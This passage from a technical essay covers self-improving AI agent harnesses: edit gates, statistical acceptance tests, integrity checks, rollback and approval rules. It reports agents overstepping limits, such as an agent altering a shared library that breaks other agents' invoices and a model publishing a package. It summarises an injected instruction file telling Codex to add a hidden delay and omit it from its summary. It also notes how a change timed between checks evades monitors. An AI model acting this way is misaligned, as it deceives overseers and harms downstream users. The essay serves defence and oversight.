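subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ B and G(h, h₀) = 1

Here h is the harness and τ is the record of one attempt at a task. R is 1 if the protected grader marks the task as solved and 0 otherwise, C is the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and B is the token budget. E is the average over tasks and attempts. The gate G compares h with the starting harness h₀ and passes h only if the modified code runs during testing and performance on held-out tasks does not fall.

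The gate rejects a harness that exceeds the budget, however many tasks it solves. If high costs only lowered its score, a harness could make up for them by solving more tasks. The new code must also run during the test, because code that never runs can't make the test fail, whatever it would do later.

Shah and Kathrotia add that an edit must never widen permissions. If P(h) is the set of files, network connections and programs that a harness may use, every new version h′ must satisfy

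P(h′) ⊆ P(h)

No descendant can then have more access than the first version, however many edits separate them. An improvement that needs more access has to go to someone with the authority to grant it. The rule is easiest to enforce when the sandbox determines P, because a harness edit then can't change P. A gate that inferred permissions from the new code could miss an indirect route, such as a request to a program with wider access.

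### Gated edits and full rewrites

Shah and Kathrotia tested their approach on 60 repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite. They started with a 142-line harness split into four modules and tried two ways of improving it. In one, a model rewrote all four modules at once, with no gate or token limit. In the other, the model edited one module at a time, and each edit had to pass the gate and stay below 110,000 tokens per task.

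The gate accepted three edits. One shortened old tool outputs in the prompt, another improved the tools for viewing files, and the third stopped the agent from finishing with an empty or untested change. The gate rejected an edit that raised the turn limit from 12 to 18. That edit had helped on the development tasks, but the agent solved fewer validation tasks with it and exceeded the token limit.

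Shah and Kathrotia then ran each harness on 40 held-out tasks, first with the model used during development, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and then with a stronger one, Gemini 4 Argon:

| Harness | Solved with Flash | Tokens per task | Solved with Argon | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 114,800 | 10.0% | 140,400 |
| Original with written rules | 2.5% | 60,500 | 15.0% | 143,900 |
| Full rewrite, no gate | 42.5% | 451,600 | 30.0% | 284,700 |
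| One module at a time, with gate | 40.0% | 46,700 | 37.5% | 64,800 |

With Flash, the full rewrite solved 17 tasks and the gated harness solved 16. With Argon, the full rewrite solved 12 and the gated harness solved 15. These differences are too small to show which approach solves more tasks. But the full rewrite clearly used more tokens, almost ten times as many as the gated harness with Flash and more than four times as many with Argon.

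The experiment can't show how much of the saving came from the gate, because the two methods also differed in how much they changed at once, their token limits, and their number of trial runs (100 for the gated search and 24 for the full rewrite). Putting a full rewrite through the same gate would separate these causes.

The first written rule forbade the agent to finish with an empty or untested change. Yet with Flash, the share of runs that ended this way rose from 15% to 30% on the 20 tasks from a project not used in development. With the gated harness, which enforced the rule in code, that share was zero.

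The gate's validation set contained only eight tasks, so each task counted for 12.5 percentage points. As a rough illustration, suppose the old and new harnesses each have a 40% chance of solving each task, independently in every run. The new one would then match or beat the old one about 60% of the time, even though the edit achieved nothing. With a test this small, a score that does not fall is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

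### Two hundred worthless edits

A stricter check also makes mistakes if it judges enough edits. Suppose a check wrongly passes 5% of worthless edits, and an improvement loop proposes 200 of them. The check will accept about

200 × 0.05 = 10

Suppose a loop proposes 200 worthless edits to an agent's prompts and code, and a check has a 5% chance of accepting each one. The chance that it accepts none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. If the loop also proposes 20 useful edits and the check passes 80% of those, it accepts on average 16 useful edits and 10 worthless ones, so more than a third of the accepted changes do nothing useful. The worthless edits still take up space in prompts and code, and some may contain faults that the tests don't measure.

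The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. If the check passes each worthless edit with a probability of 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025, the chance of accepting any of 200 worthless edits is at most 5%. However, the check also rejects more of the useful edits unless it has more data.

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* gives a rule that shows how much data this takes. In each of T rounds, the system settles on up to K candidates and only then draws m fresh tasks. Let Δ̂ be the measured change in the failure rate and Δ the true change. With probability at least 1 − δ, every comparison satisfies

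Δ ≤ Δ̂ + √(2 ln(KT/δ) / m)

The system accepts a candidate only if the right-hand side is below zero, so that even the pessimistic estimate is an improvement. With 20 rounds of 10 candidates and δ = 0.05, the requirements are:

| Fresh tasks in each round | Measured improvement needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 41 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 13 percentage points |
| 6,600 | 5 percentage points |

Confirming a 5-point improvement takes about 2,400 tasks for a single comparison and 6,600 after correcting for 200 comparisons. Using fresh tasks in each round increases the total more, to 132,000 over 20 rounds. The rule that gives these figures is cautious because it assumes that results vary as much as possible. If most tasks turn out the same before and after an edit, a test that takes this into account needs far fewer.

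### Why the tasks must be fresh

Reusing one set of validation tasks would take far fewer resources, but each acceptance or refusal reveals something about those tasks, and later edits can come to fit them. The remedy is fresh tasks or statistical methods designed for repeated use of the same data. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* points out that keeping the tasks secret does not solve the problem, because the decisions still influence what the system proposes next. Correcting for the number of tests does not solve it either.

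Repeating a task reduces the effect of luck, but it is no substitute for testing on different tasks. Fifty orders from one customer may provide little more evidence than one if they all use the same date format. An operator with few fresh tasks can first screen edits on reusable development tasks and send only the best one or two to the gate. New work is a good source of fresh tasks because nobody could have fitted an edit to orders that had not yet arrived.

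An average score can rise despite an important loss on some tasks. Suppose a validation set for the date library contains 70 sales reports and 30 invoices, and the original library handles 50 of the reports and all the invoices correctly. After A's edit, it handles all 70 reports correctly but only 12 invoices. The total rises from 80 to 82, so the average improves slightly even though most invoices now carry the wrong date. The check therefore needs a separate limit on losses for each program that loads the library, and enough tasks from each program to test that limit.

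The formula also depends on the grader being right. If the failure rate it reports for each version can be off by up to η, the measured improvement must be 2η larger. An error of up to 2 points would add 4 points to every requirement in the table. Without evidence for such a limit, the test shows only that the new version scores better with the grader.

### Forecasting the effect of an edit

Since evaluation is expensive, a system can try to catch bad edits beforehand. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, added a forecasting program, the Improvement Dynamics Model, to hyperagents. This is the predictor that, as described earlier, raised the share of held-out programming tasks solved from about 22% to almost 30%. For a programming benchmark, it works as follows:

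1. The meta agent drafts an edit.
2. The forecasting program gives a language model the draft, the current agent's results and the records of earlier edits. For each task, the model estimates the probability that the new agent will solve it, submit a wrong solution, fail to finish, or finish without submitting anything.
3. The program turns these estimates into a predicted score ŷ and subtracts b, the average error of its past predictions. If ŷ − b is lower than the current agent's actual score, the meta agent sees the forecast and gets one chance to revise its draft.
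4. The system evaluates the resulting agent whatever the final forecast.

The Improvement Dynamics Model never refuses an edit, so it is an aid to revision rather than an admission check. Its detailed forecasts can help locate a fault. For the edit with the misplaced quotation marks, mentioned earlier, it gave each task a 0.88 probability of not finishing, which pointed to a broken program rather than poor reasoning. The meta agent repaired the quotation marks, and the new version solved 11 tasks.

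Forecasts improved results on held-out tasks, but a full run with them used about 170 million tokens, compared with 49 million for ordinary hyperagents. When Xie and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tokens, the one with forecasts still scored 10.9% higher on a measure that rewards finding good agents early.

Much of the benefit may come from taking a second look at each draft, with or without a forecast. Xie and colleagues also tested a version that revised every draft once without a forecast. On the same measure, multiplied by 100, the version with forecasts did better by 4.42 points over 40 rounds, but the confidence interval ran from −6.54 to 9.25. With five runs of each method, the experiment can't show that forecasts are better than asking the meta agent to reconsider. Xataka also cautions that the study does not show that the method works in real projects or removes the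 need for human supervision.

The meta agent can also update the forecasting program. Every five rounds, it proposes a new version, which the system compares with the current one on the next five edits. The results of those edits did not exist when the meta agent wrote the proposal. The new version takes over only if it predicts individual tasks better and does not predict the overall score worse. Changes to the forecasting program at any other time don't count, so the meta agent can't alter it while working on the agent whose results the program predicts.

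### Promotion to shared state

An edit that passes its checks should first take effect only in the agent's own copy. Promoting it to other agents requires separate evidence, because their data and permissions may differ. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* warns that a workaround that suits one team can spread through a shared library to teams for which it is wrong. Shah and Kathrotia suggest a similar division between models, in which a change enters the shared core only if it helps or makes no difference with every model tested. Otherwise, it stays in an add-on for the model it suits.

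A staged release exposes a few agents to the change before the rest. In the date example, it could go like this:

1. A uses the day-first library in its own folder, and the sales report works.
2. The operator runs copies of B and C on last week's orders with both versions of the library, without sending anything, and compares the due dates.
3. If the dates match, B uses the new version for a small share of real invoices.
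4. If no fault appears, B and C switch to it completely.

A's edit would fail at the second stage, where an order dated 04/03/2026 gets two different due dates. No customer would receive a wrong invoice, and A could keep its private copy.

Each stage has to cover enough work and enough time to reveal a fault. If a change spoils one invoice in a hundred, a trial with 50 invoices has a 61% chance of missing it, while a trial with 300 has about a 5% chance. In the original example, C loaded the edited library only when the machine restarted on Saturday, so a live trial that ended on Friday would not have tested the edit's effect on C. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* also recommends recording which version each deployment uses, so that the operator can find everyone affected by a faulty version.

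A second reviewer helps only if they can notice what the first one missed. If two reviewers each overlook 20% of harmful edits and their mistakes are independent, 4% of harmful edits get past both. If they use the same model and see the same favourable score, close to 20% may still get past both. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments with poisoned practice tasks, three automated reviewers all endorsed an insecure rule because it raised the score. For a shared library, a good second reviewer is someone responsible for another program that loads it. In the date example, the person who looks after invoices would be more likely than A's user to ask what happens to orders with the month first.

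An expiry date on a promoted change forces someone to review it again. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* describes how temporary workarounds become standing rules, and recommends time limits on agents' permissions. Operators can also set time limits on code and stored instructions. For example, a rule that a supplier's dates start with the day could expire after 90 days unless someone confirms it against recent orders, since the supplier may have changed its format.

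Permissions can safely expire automatically, because the agent only has to ask again. Removing a code change is riskier, because other programs may have come to depend on the new behaviour. The operator should therefore get a warning before a code change expires and test the older version before restoring it. A security fix should stay in force until a tested replacement is ready, even if nobody responds to the warning.

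## Detecting and undoing a change

Some harmful changes pass every admission check, and others never go through one. Operators can look for both kinds by comparing the runtime the agent is supposed to use, called the declared runtime, with the one it is actually using.

### Comparing the declared runtime with the real one

The declared runtime can take the form of a manifest, a list of files with the expected hash of each. A build service creates the manifest from the approved version and stores it where the agent can't write. A checking program with more privileges than the agent then works as follows:

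1. Before a session starts, it hashes every listed file and compares the results with the manifest.
2. It looks for files that are not on the list, because a new plugin or instruction file can change an agent's behaviour without altering any existing file.
3. It repeats both checks at intervals while the session runs.
4. It sends the results to storage outside the agent's machine. If anything differs, it stops the session or alerts someone.

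A hash tree already protects a read-only image in a similar way to a manifest, so a manifest adds the most protection in folders that must stay writable but contain files that rarely change, such as settings and a team's written instructions.

A simulated attack in NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows why checks should be repeated and should cover new files. During a project's build, a malicious library wrote an instruction file for Codex. The file told Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and not to mention the delay in its summary of the changes. A check made only before the build would have found nothing, but a manifest check afterward would have caught the new file. A reviewer who relied on the agent's summary would have been misled. NVIDIA recommends pinning exact library versions, protecting instruction files and monitoring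 for unexpected modifications. OpenAI concluded that the attack adds little to the risk that a compromised library already poses.

The longer the interval between checks, the further a change can spread before it is found. In the date example, A edited the shared library on Wednesday at 14:10. An hourly check would have found the edit at 15:00, three hours before B loaded it, but a check at midnight would have found it only after B had printed the first wrong invoices.

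The checking program's log also has to be protected from the agent. A separate service can store the log and let the machine add records but not alter or delete them. An agent that gained administrator rights on the machine could then stop or falsify later records but not rewrite those already stored. Numbering the records and sending one every minute, even when nothing happens, makes gaps visible. For recovery, the most useful record is the hash of each library or setting that a program loads, with the time and the session. Such logs can contain customers' data and secrets, so they need their own access limits.

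### Changes that the comparison misses

A file check can't detect altered code that a running program holds in memory. If a developer restored the date library but forgot to restart C, every hash would match the manifest while C kept using the altered version. Comparing the log of loaded versions with the manifest would reveal this, but it wouldn't reveal a plugin that changes a function in memory after loading.

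A change can also come and go between two checks. If checks run every T minutes and a change lasts d minutes, with d shorter than T, the chance of missing it is

1 − d/T

when the change starts at a random time. An hourly check misses a ten-minute change 83% of the time. An agent that can see the schedule could do worse than random, by accident or on purpose. The remedy is to have the operating system report each write as it happens, or to have each program check a library's hash as it loads.

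Faults in authorised changes are even harder to detect. If someone had approved A's edit, the manifest would contain the new hash, and every check would pass while B printed wrong due dates. Finding such faults requires testing behaviour. Tallam recommends regularly comparing an agent's behaviour with a baseline and raising an alert when the total deviation grows, because reviewing edits one by one can miss gradual drift. For B, a program could process the same sample order every hour and compare the due date with the known answer. An order dated 04/03/2026 would expose A's edit within the hour, but one dated 04/04/2026 would not because it reads the same in either format.

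### Recovering from the date library edit

In the earlier version of the example that involved machine images, a developer restored the library on three machines on Monday evening, and on Tuesday a fourth machine started from an image that still contained the edit. A fuller recovery would go in this order:

| Step | In the date example | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new loads | Pause the agents on all three machines, block the altered version and withdraw Wednesday's image | Hash of the altered library; every place programs can load it from |
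| 2. Find every session and image that loaded it | A from Wednesday 14:10, B from Wednesday 18:00, C from Saturday 02:00, and six agents on the two new machines from Thursday 09:00 | Log of loaded versions; contents of each image; which image each machine started from |
| 3. Restore the library | Put back the version from before the edit and restart the agents | A saved copy and its hash, from storage the agents can't write to; a history of later edits |
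| 4. Discard derived data | Delete stored due dates, queued reminders and notes based on them | A link from each item to the inputs and library version behind it |
| 5. Revoke credentials | Replace any password or approval that the altered software could have exposed or misused | Which credentials each session could read, and which it used |
| 6. Rerun affected work | Recalculate every due date since Wednesday 18:00 and correct those that differ | The original orders; a log of every invoice and reminder sent |

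Software can do part of the second step. *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* describes Cordis, a plugin framework that checks each component's direct and indirect imports and marks the component as stale if any of them has changed. Cordis then reloads all the stale components together. If one fails to load, it restores the previous versions of all of them. This finds dependents inside one running program, but finding affected machines, images and printed invoices requires the load log.

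The third step can destroy other people's work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a small text file after someone else had also edited it. Restoring the saved file erased the later work every time. The second method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, and otherwise left the decision to a person. The third method compared the saved version, the agent's version and the current version. It removed only the agent's edit when the later change was in another paragraph, and left the decision to a person when both changes affected the same line. If a developer had added a security fix to the date library on Friday, restoring Wednesday morning's copy would have removed the fix too.

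Restoring the library also breaks the sales report again. If A still has write access, it may make the same edit next week. The operator therefore has to remove that access and give A a private copy of the library before restarting A.

Credentials need attention even without evidence of theft. Collins reports that the retrained model in Irregular's experiment could reproduce planted values, including an invented API key. Reinstalling the old model would stop further leaks, but it would not make a key secret again if someone had already obtained it, so the owner of a real key would have to cancel it.

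### Reruns that repeat an action

Rerunning work is risky if the earlier run had effects on other systems. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a payment through a simulated bank, then restored the agent to a checkpoint (a saved state) from just before the payment. The agent paid again in all ten trials, but made no duplicate payments in ten trials without a restore. Banks commonly recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the restored agent generated a new number, so the simulated bank treated the request as a new payment.

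A restore can also bring back a one-time approval that the agent has already used. In the same experiments, a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one, while a service that checked only the signature accepted both attempts. Zheng and colleagues examined 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensured an outside action would run exactly once.

Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log. If the call meant the same as an earlier one, the agent would get the recorded reply and the call would not run again. If it meant something different, the system would block it until the agent's work continued under a new, explicitly labelled branch. They had not yet built this, and the language model could make mistakes when comparing calls. *Resume Means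 Resume* (2026) describes a related repair in the software that saves and loads checkpoints.

The rule can be simpler in B's case because each order has a fixed number. A broker can reject a second invoice for the same order unless the request marks it as a correction. The rerun can then recalculate all the due dates and send corrected invoices only to customers whose date was wrong.

### Memories formed under the altered code

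On Saturday, C reminded a customer about an invoice that seemed eight days late. Suppose C also saved a note that this customer pays late. The note remains after the developer restores the library, so C may write to the customer more sternly next month.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) treats an agent's current conversation as always reversible, because the harness can cut it back to an earlier point. Changes to persistent memory are harder to undo because the content is copied in more places. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), summaries and search indexes can bring deleted content back after an apparent clean-up. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) adds that deleting a stored record does not change the summaries, plans and cached text of a session already running.

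Deletion can still work well when the operator knows what to delete. In *MemPoison* (2026), removing the entry that researchers had planted restored normal behaviour in more than 90% of the cases they examined. Real operators first have to find the entry. *MemAudit* (2026) ranks suspicious entries after harm has occurred, partly by estimating how much each one contributed to the harm.

Records of where each memory came from also help. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways of cleaning a contaminated memory store. The best method deleted entries from untrusted sources and scored 0.64 on the test's recovery measure, while searching for suspicious content scored 0.036, close to the score for doing nothing. No automatic method could remove a harmful instruction from an otherwise useful memory without losing the useful part. Deleting entries from untrusted sources would also miss C's note, because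 C is a trusted agent. The operator could find the note only if it recorded which version of the date library C was using.

### The "Layered Mutability" experiment

Tallam's *Layered Mutability* (April 2026) tests what happens when an operator restores one part of an agent but not its memory. The framework has five layers: the model's original training, later training that shapes its conduct, its written self-description, its memory, and changes to its weights during use. A change in one layer can spread to another. An edited self-description affects what an agent stores in memory, and those memories remain after an operator restores the description. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem, which gets worse the longer the operator waits.

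The experiment used the model gpt-4.1-mini with two self-descriptions, one careful and open about uncertainty, the other brief and decisive. To build up memory, the agent went through repeated exchanges in which a user asked for quick, confident answers. It then answered five workplace questions, such as whether to release a software fix after only a basic test. Another model, gpt-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7:

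| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Decisive | None | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| Edited, with memory | Decisive | From the exchanges | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Reverted | Careful | From the exchanges | 5.4 | 4.0 |

The share of the change that remained after the careful description returned, which Tallam calls the hysteresis ratio, is

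H = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two thirds of the shift towards a decisive style therefore remained. The same calculation for thoroughness gives 0.94, so almost none of the lost thoroughness came back.

Tallam describes the experiment as preliminary. It covered one family of models and five questions, and a model from that family did the scoring. The result may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the reverted agent was just following a stored preference, since the user had asked it to remember that the team valued speed. Running an agent with the careful description through the same exchanges would show how much the edited description itself contributed.

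The experiment shows that an agent's behaviour can remain very different from what it was originally, even after a visible file is restored. But the change was not necessarily irreversible. Deleting the memory as well would have recreated the control condition, although the agent would also have lost anything useful it had stored.

### Effects outside the recovery model

Restoring an agent completely does not undo its effects on other people and systems. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (October 2026) warns that rollback covers only effects within its recovery model, meaning those the system tracks and can reverse. For example, restoring the software does not heal a person injured by a robot or give a clinic's patient back a missed chance for treatment.

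*A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability*, by Shi, Zhang and Cui, gives a test for what lies inside the boundary of recovery. A file or other location is inside if the system alone can change it and can also restore its earlier state. Otherwise it is outside. A temporary file that only the system can reach is inside. A shared date library is outside, even with a saved copy, because other programs read it and may already have acted on its contents.

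A single task can begin with a step that the system can undo and continue with one that it can't. If B opens a connection to a mail server and sends an invoice through it, the system can close the connection but can't recall the invoice. Shi, Zhang and Cui describe two ways to deal with output that can't be recalled.

One safeguard is to withhold output until the state that produced it is certain to last. B could hold each evening's invoices overnight while a separate program checked the due dates on a sample. Wednesday's wrong invoices would never have gone out. Without the check, the delay would achieve nothing, since no error appeared until Monday.

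Compensation is a further action that restores something close enough to the earlier state, such as a refund or a corrected invoice. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs an agent's actions and, if a task fails, compensates for them in reverse order, using an undo action that developers have declared for each tool. Compensation may not reverse every effect of a mistake. For example, a customer who receives an invoice with a corrected due date may already have paid a month early.

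Removing a published package, such as the one an Anthropic model put on PyPI, stops new downloads from the registry but does not undo what the package did on systems that already ran it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems for agents and finds that all of them still need a separate way to deal with effects that have already reached outside services. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it, so that an operator who discovers a bad record can list the actions that need compensation.

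### Actions that need approval in advance

If nobody can undo an action, the decision has to come before it. Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes. To count as restorable, an action must meet three conditions: the system has a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its operator can put that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The examples below apply their classes to the date example:

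| Class | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Act freely | Read an order |
| R1, restorable | Act, then notify | Edit a private copy of the library after saving the original |
| R2, compensable at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Rent a server that the company can cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Ask each time | Change who may write to the shared library |
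| R4, irreversible | Never without authorisation | Send an invoice or publish a package |

To estimate the burden on users, Waghmare and Sufi applied an approval policy based on these classes to records of earlier agent runs. The policy would have required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, about 1.6 times per run. It would also have required approval before the relevant action in all 29 successful attacks where the researchers could identify that action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. This advantage came entirely from treating web visits as a possible way for data to leave. Because the runs had already taken place, the test can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful requests.

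The classes are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels with help from an AI model, only 75 of the ratings matched the drafts, and 67 were stricter. A label also depends on the action's context. A's edit to the library looks restorable from the file alone, but B uses the edited library to produce invoices the same evening, so the edit belongs with the irreversible actions.

On this reasoning, an agent should need prior authorisation to:

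- send messages, money or confidential data outside the organisation, or publish a package
- change shared code, settings or memory that other programs act on automatically
- deploy a model that other agents or services use
- change permissions, credentials or the programs that enforce them
- delete the only copy of anything, including backups and logs

The company can approve B's invoices as a group rather than one at a time, with a broker enforcing limits on recipients, amounts and the number per day. For unusual actions, the approval request should include a plan for undoing them. *POLAR* (2026) derives such a plan before the action runs so that a reviewer can inspect it, and the lack of a workable plan is a reason to refuse. Deleting backups or logs requires particular caution because it can make an otherwise reversible mistake permanent.
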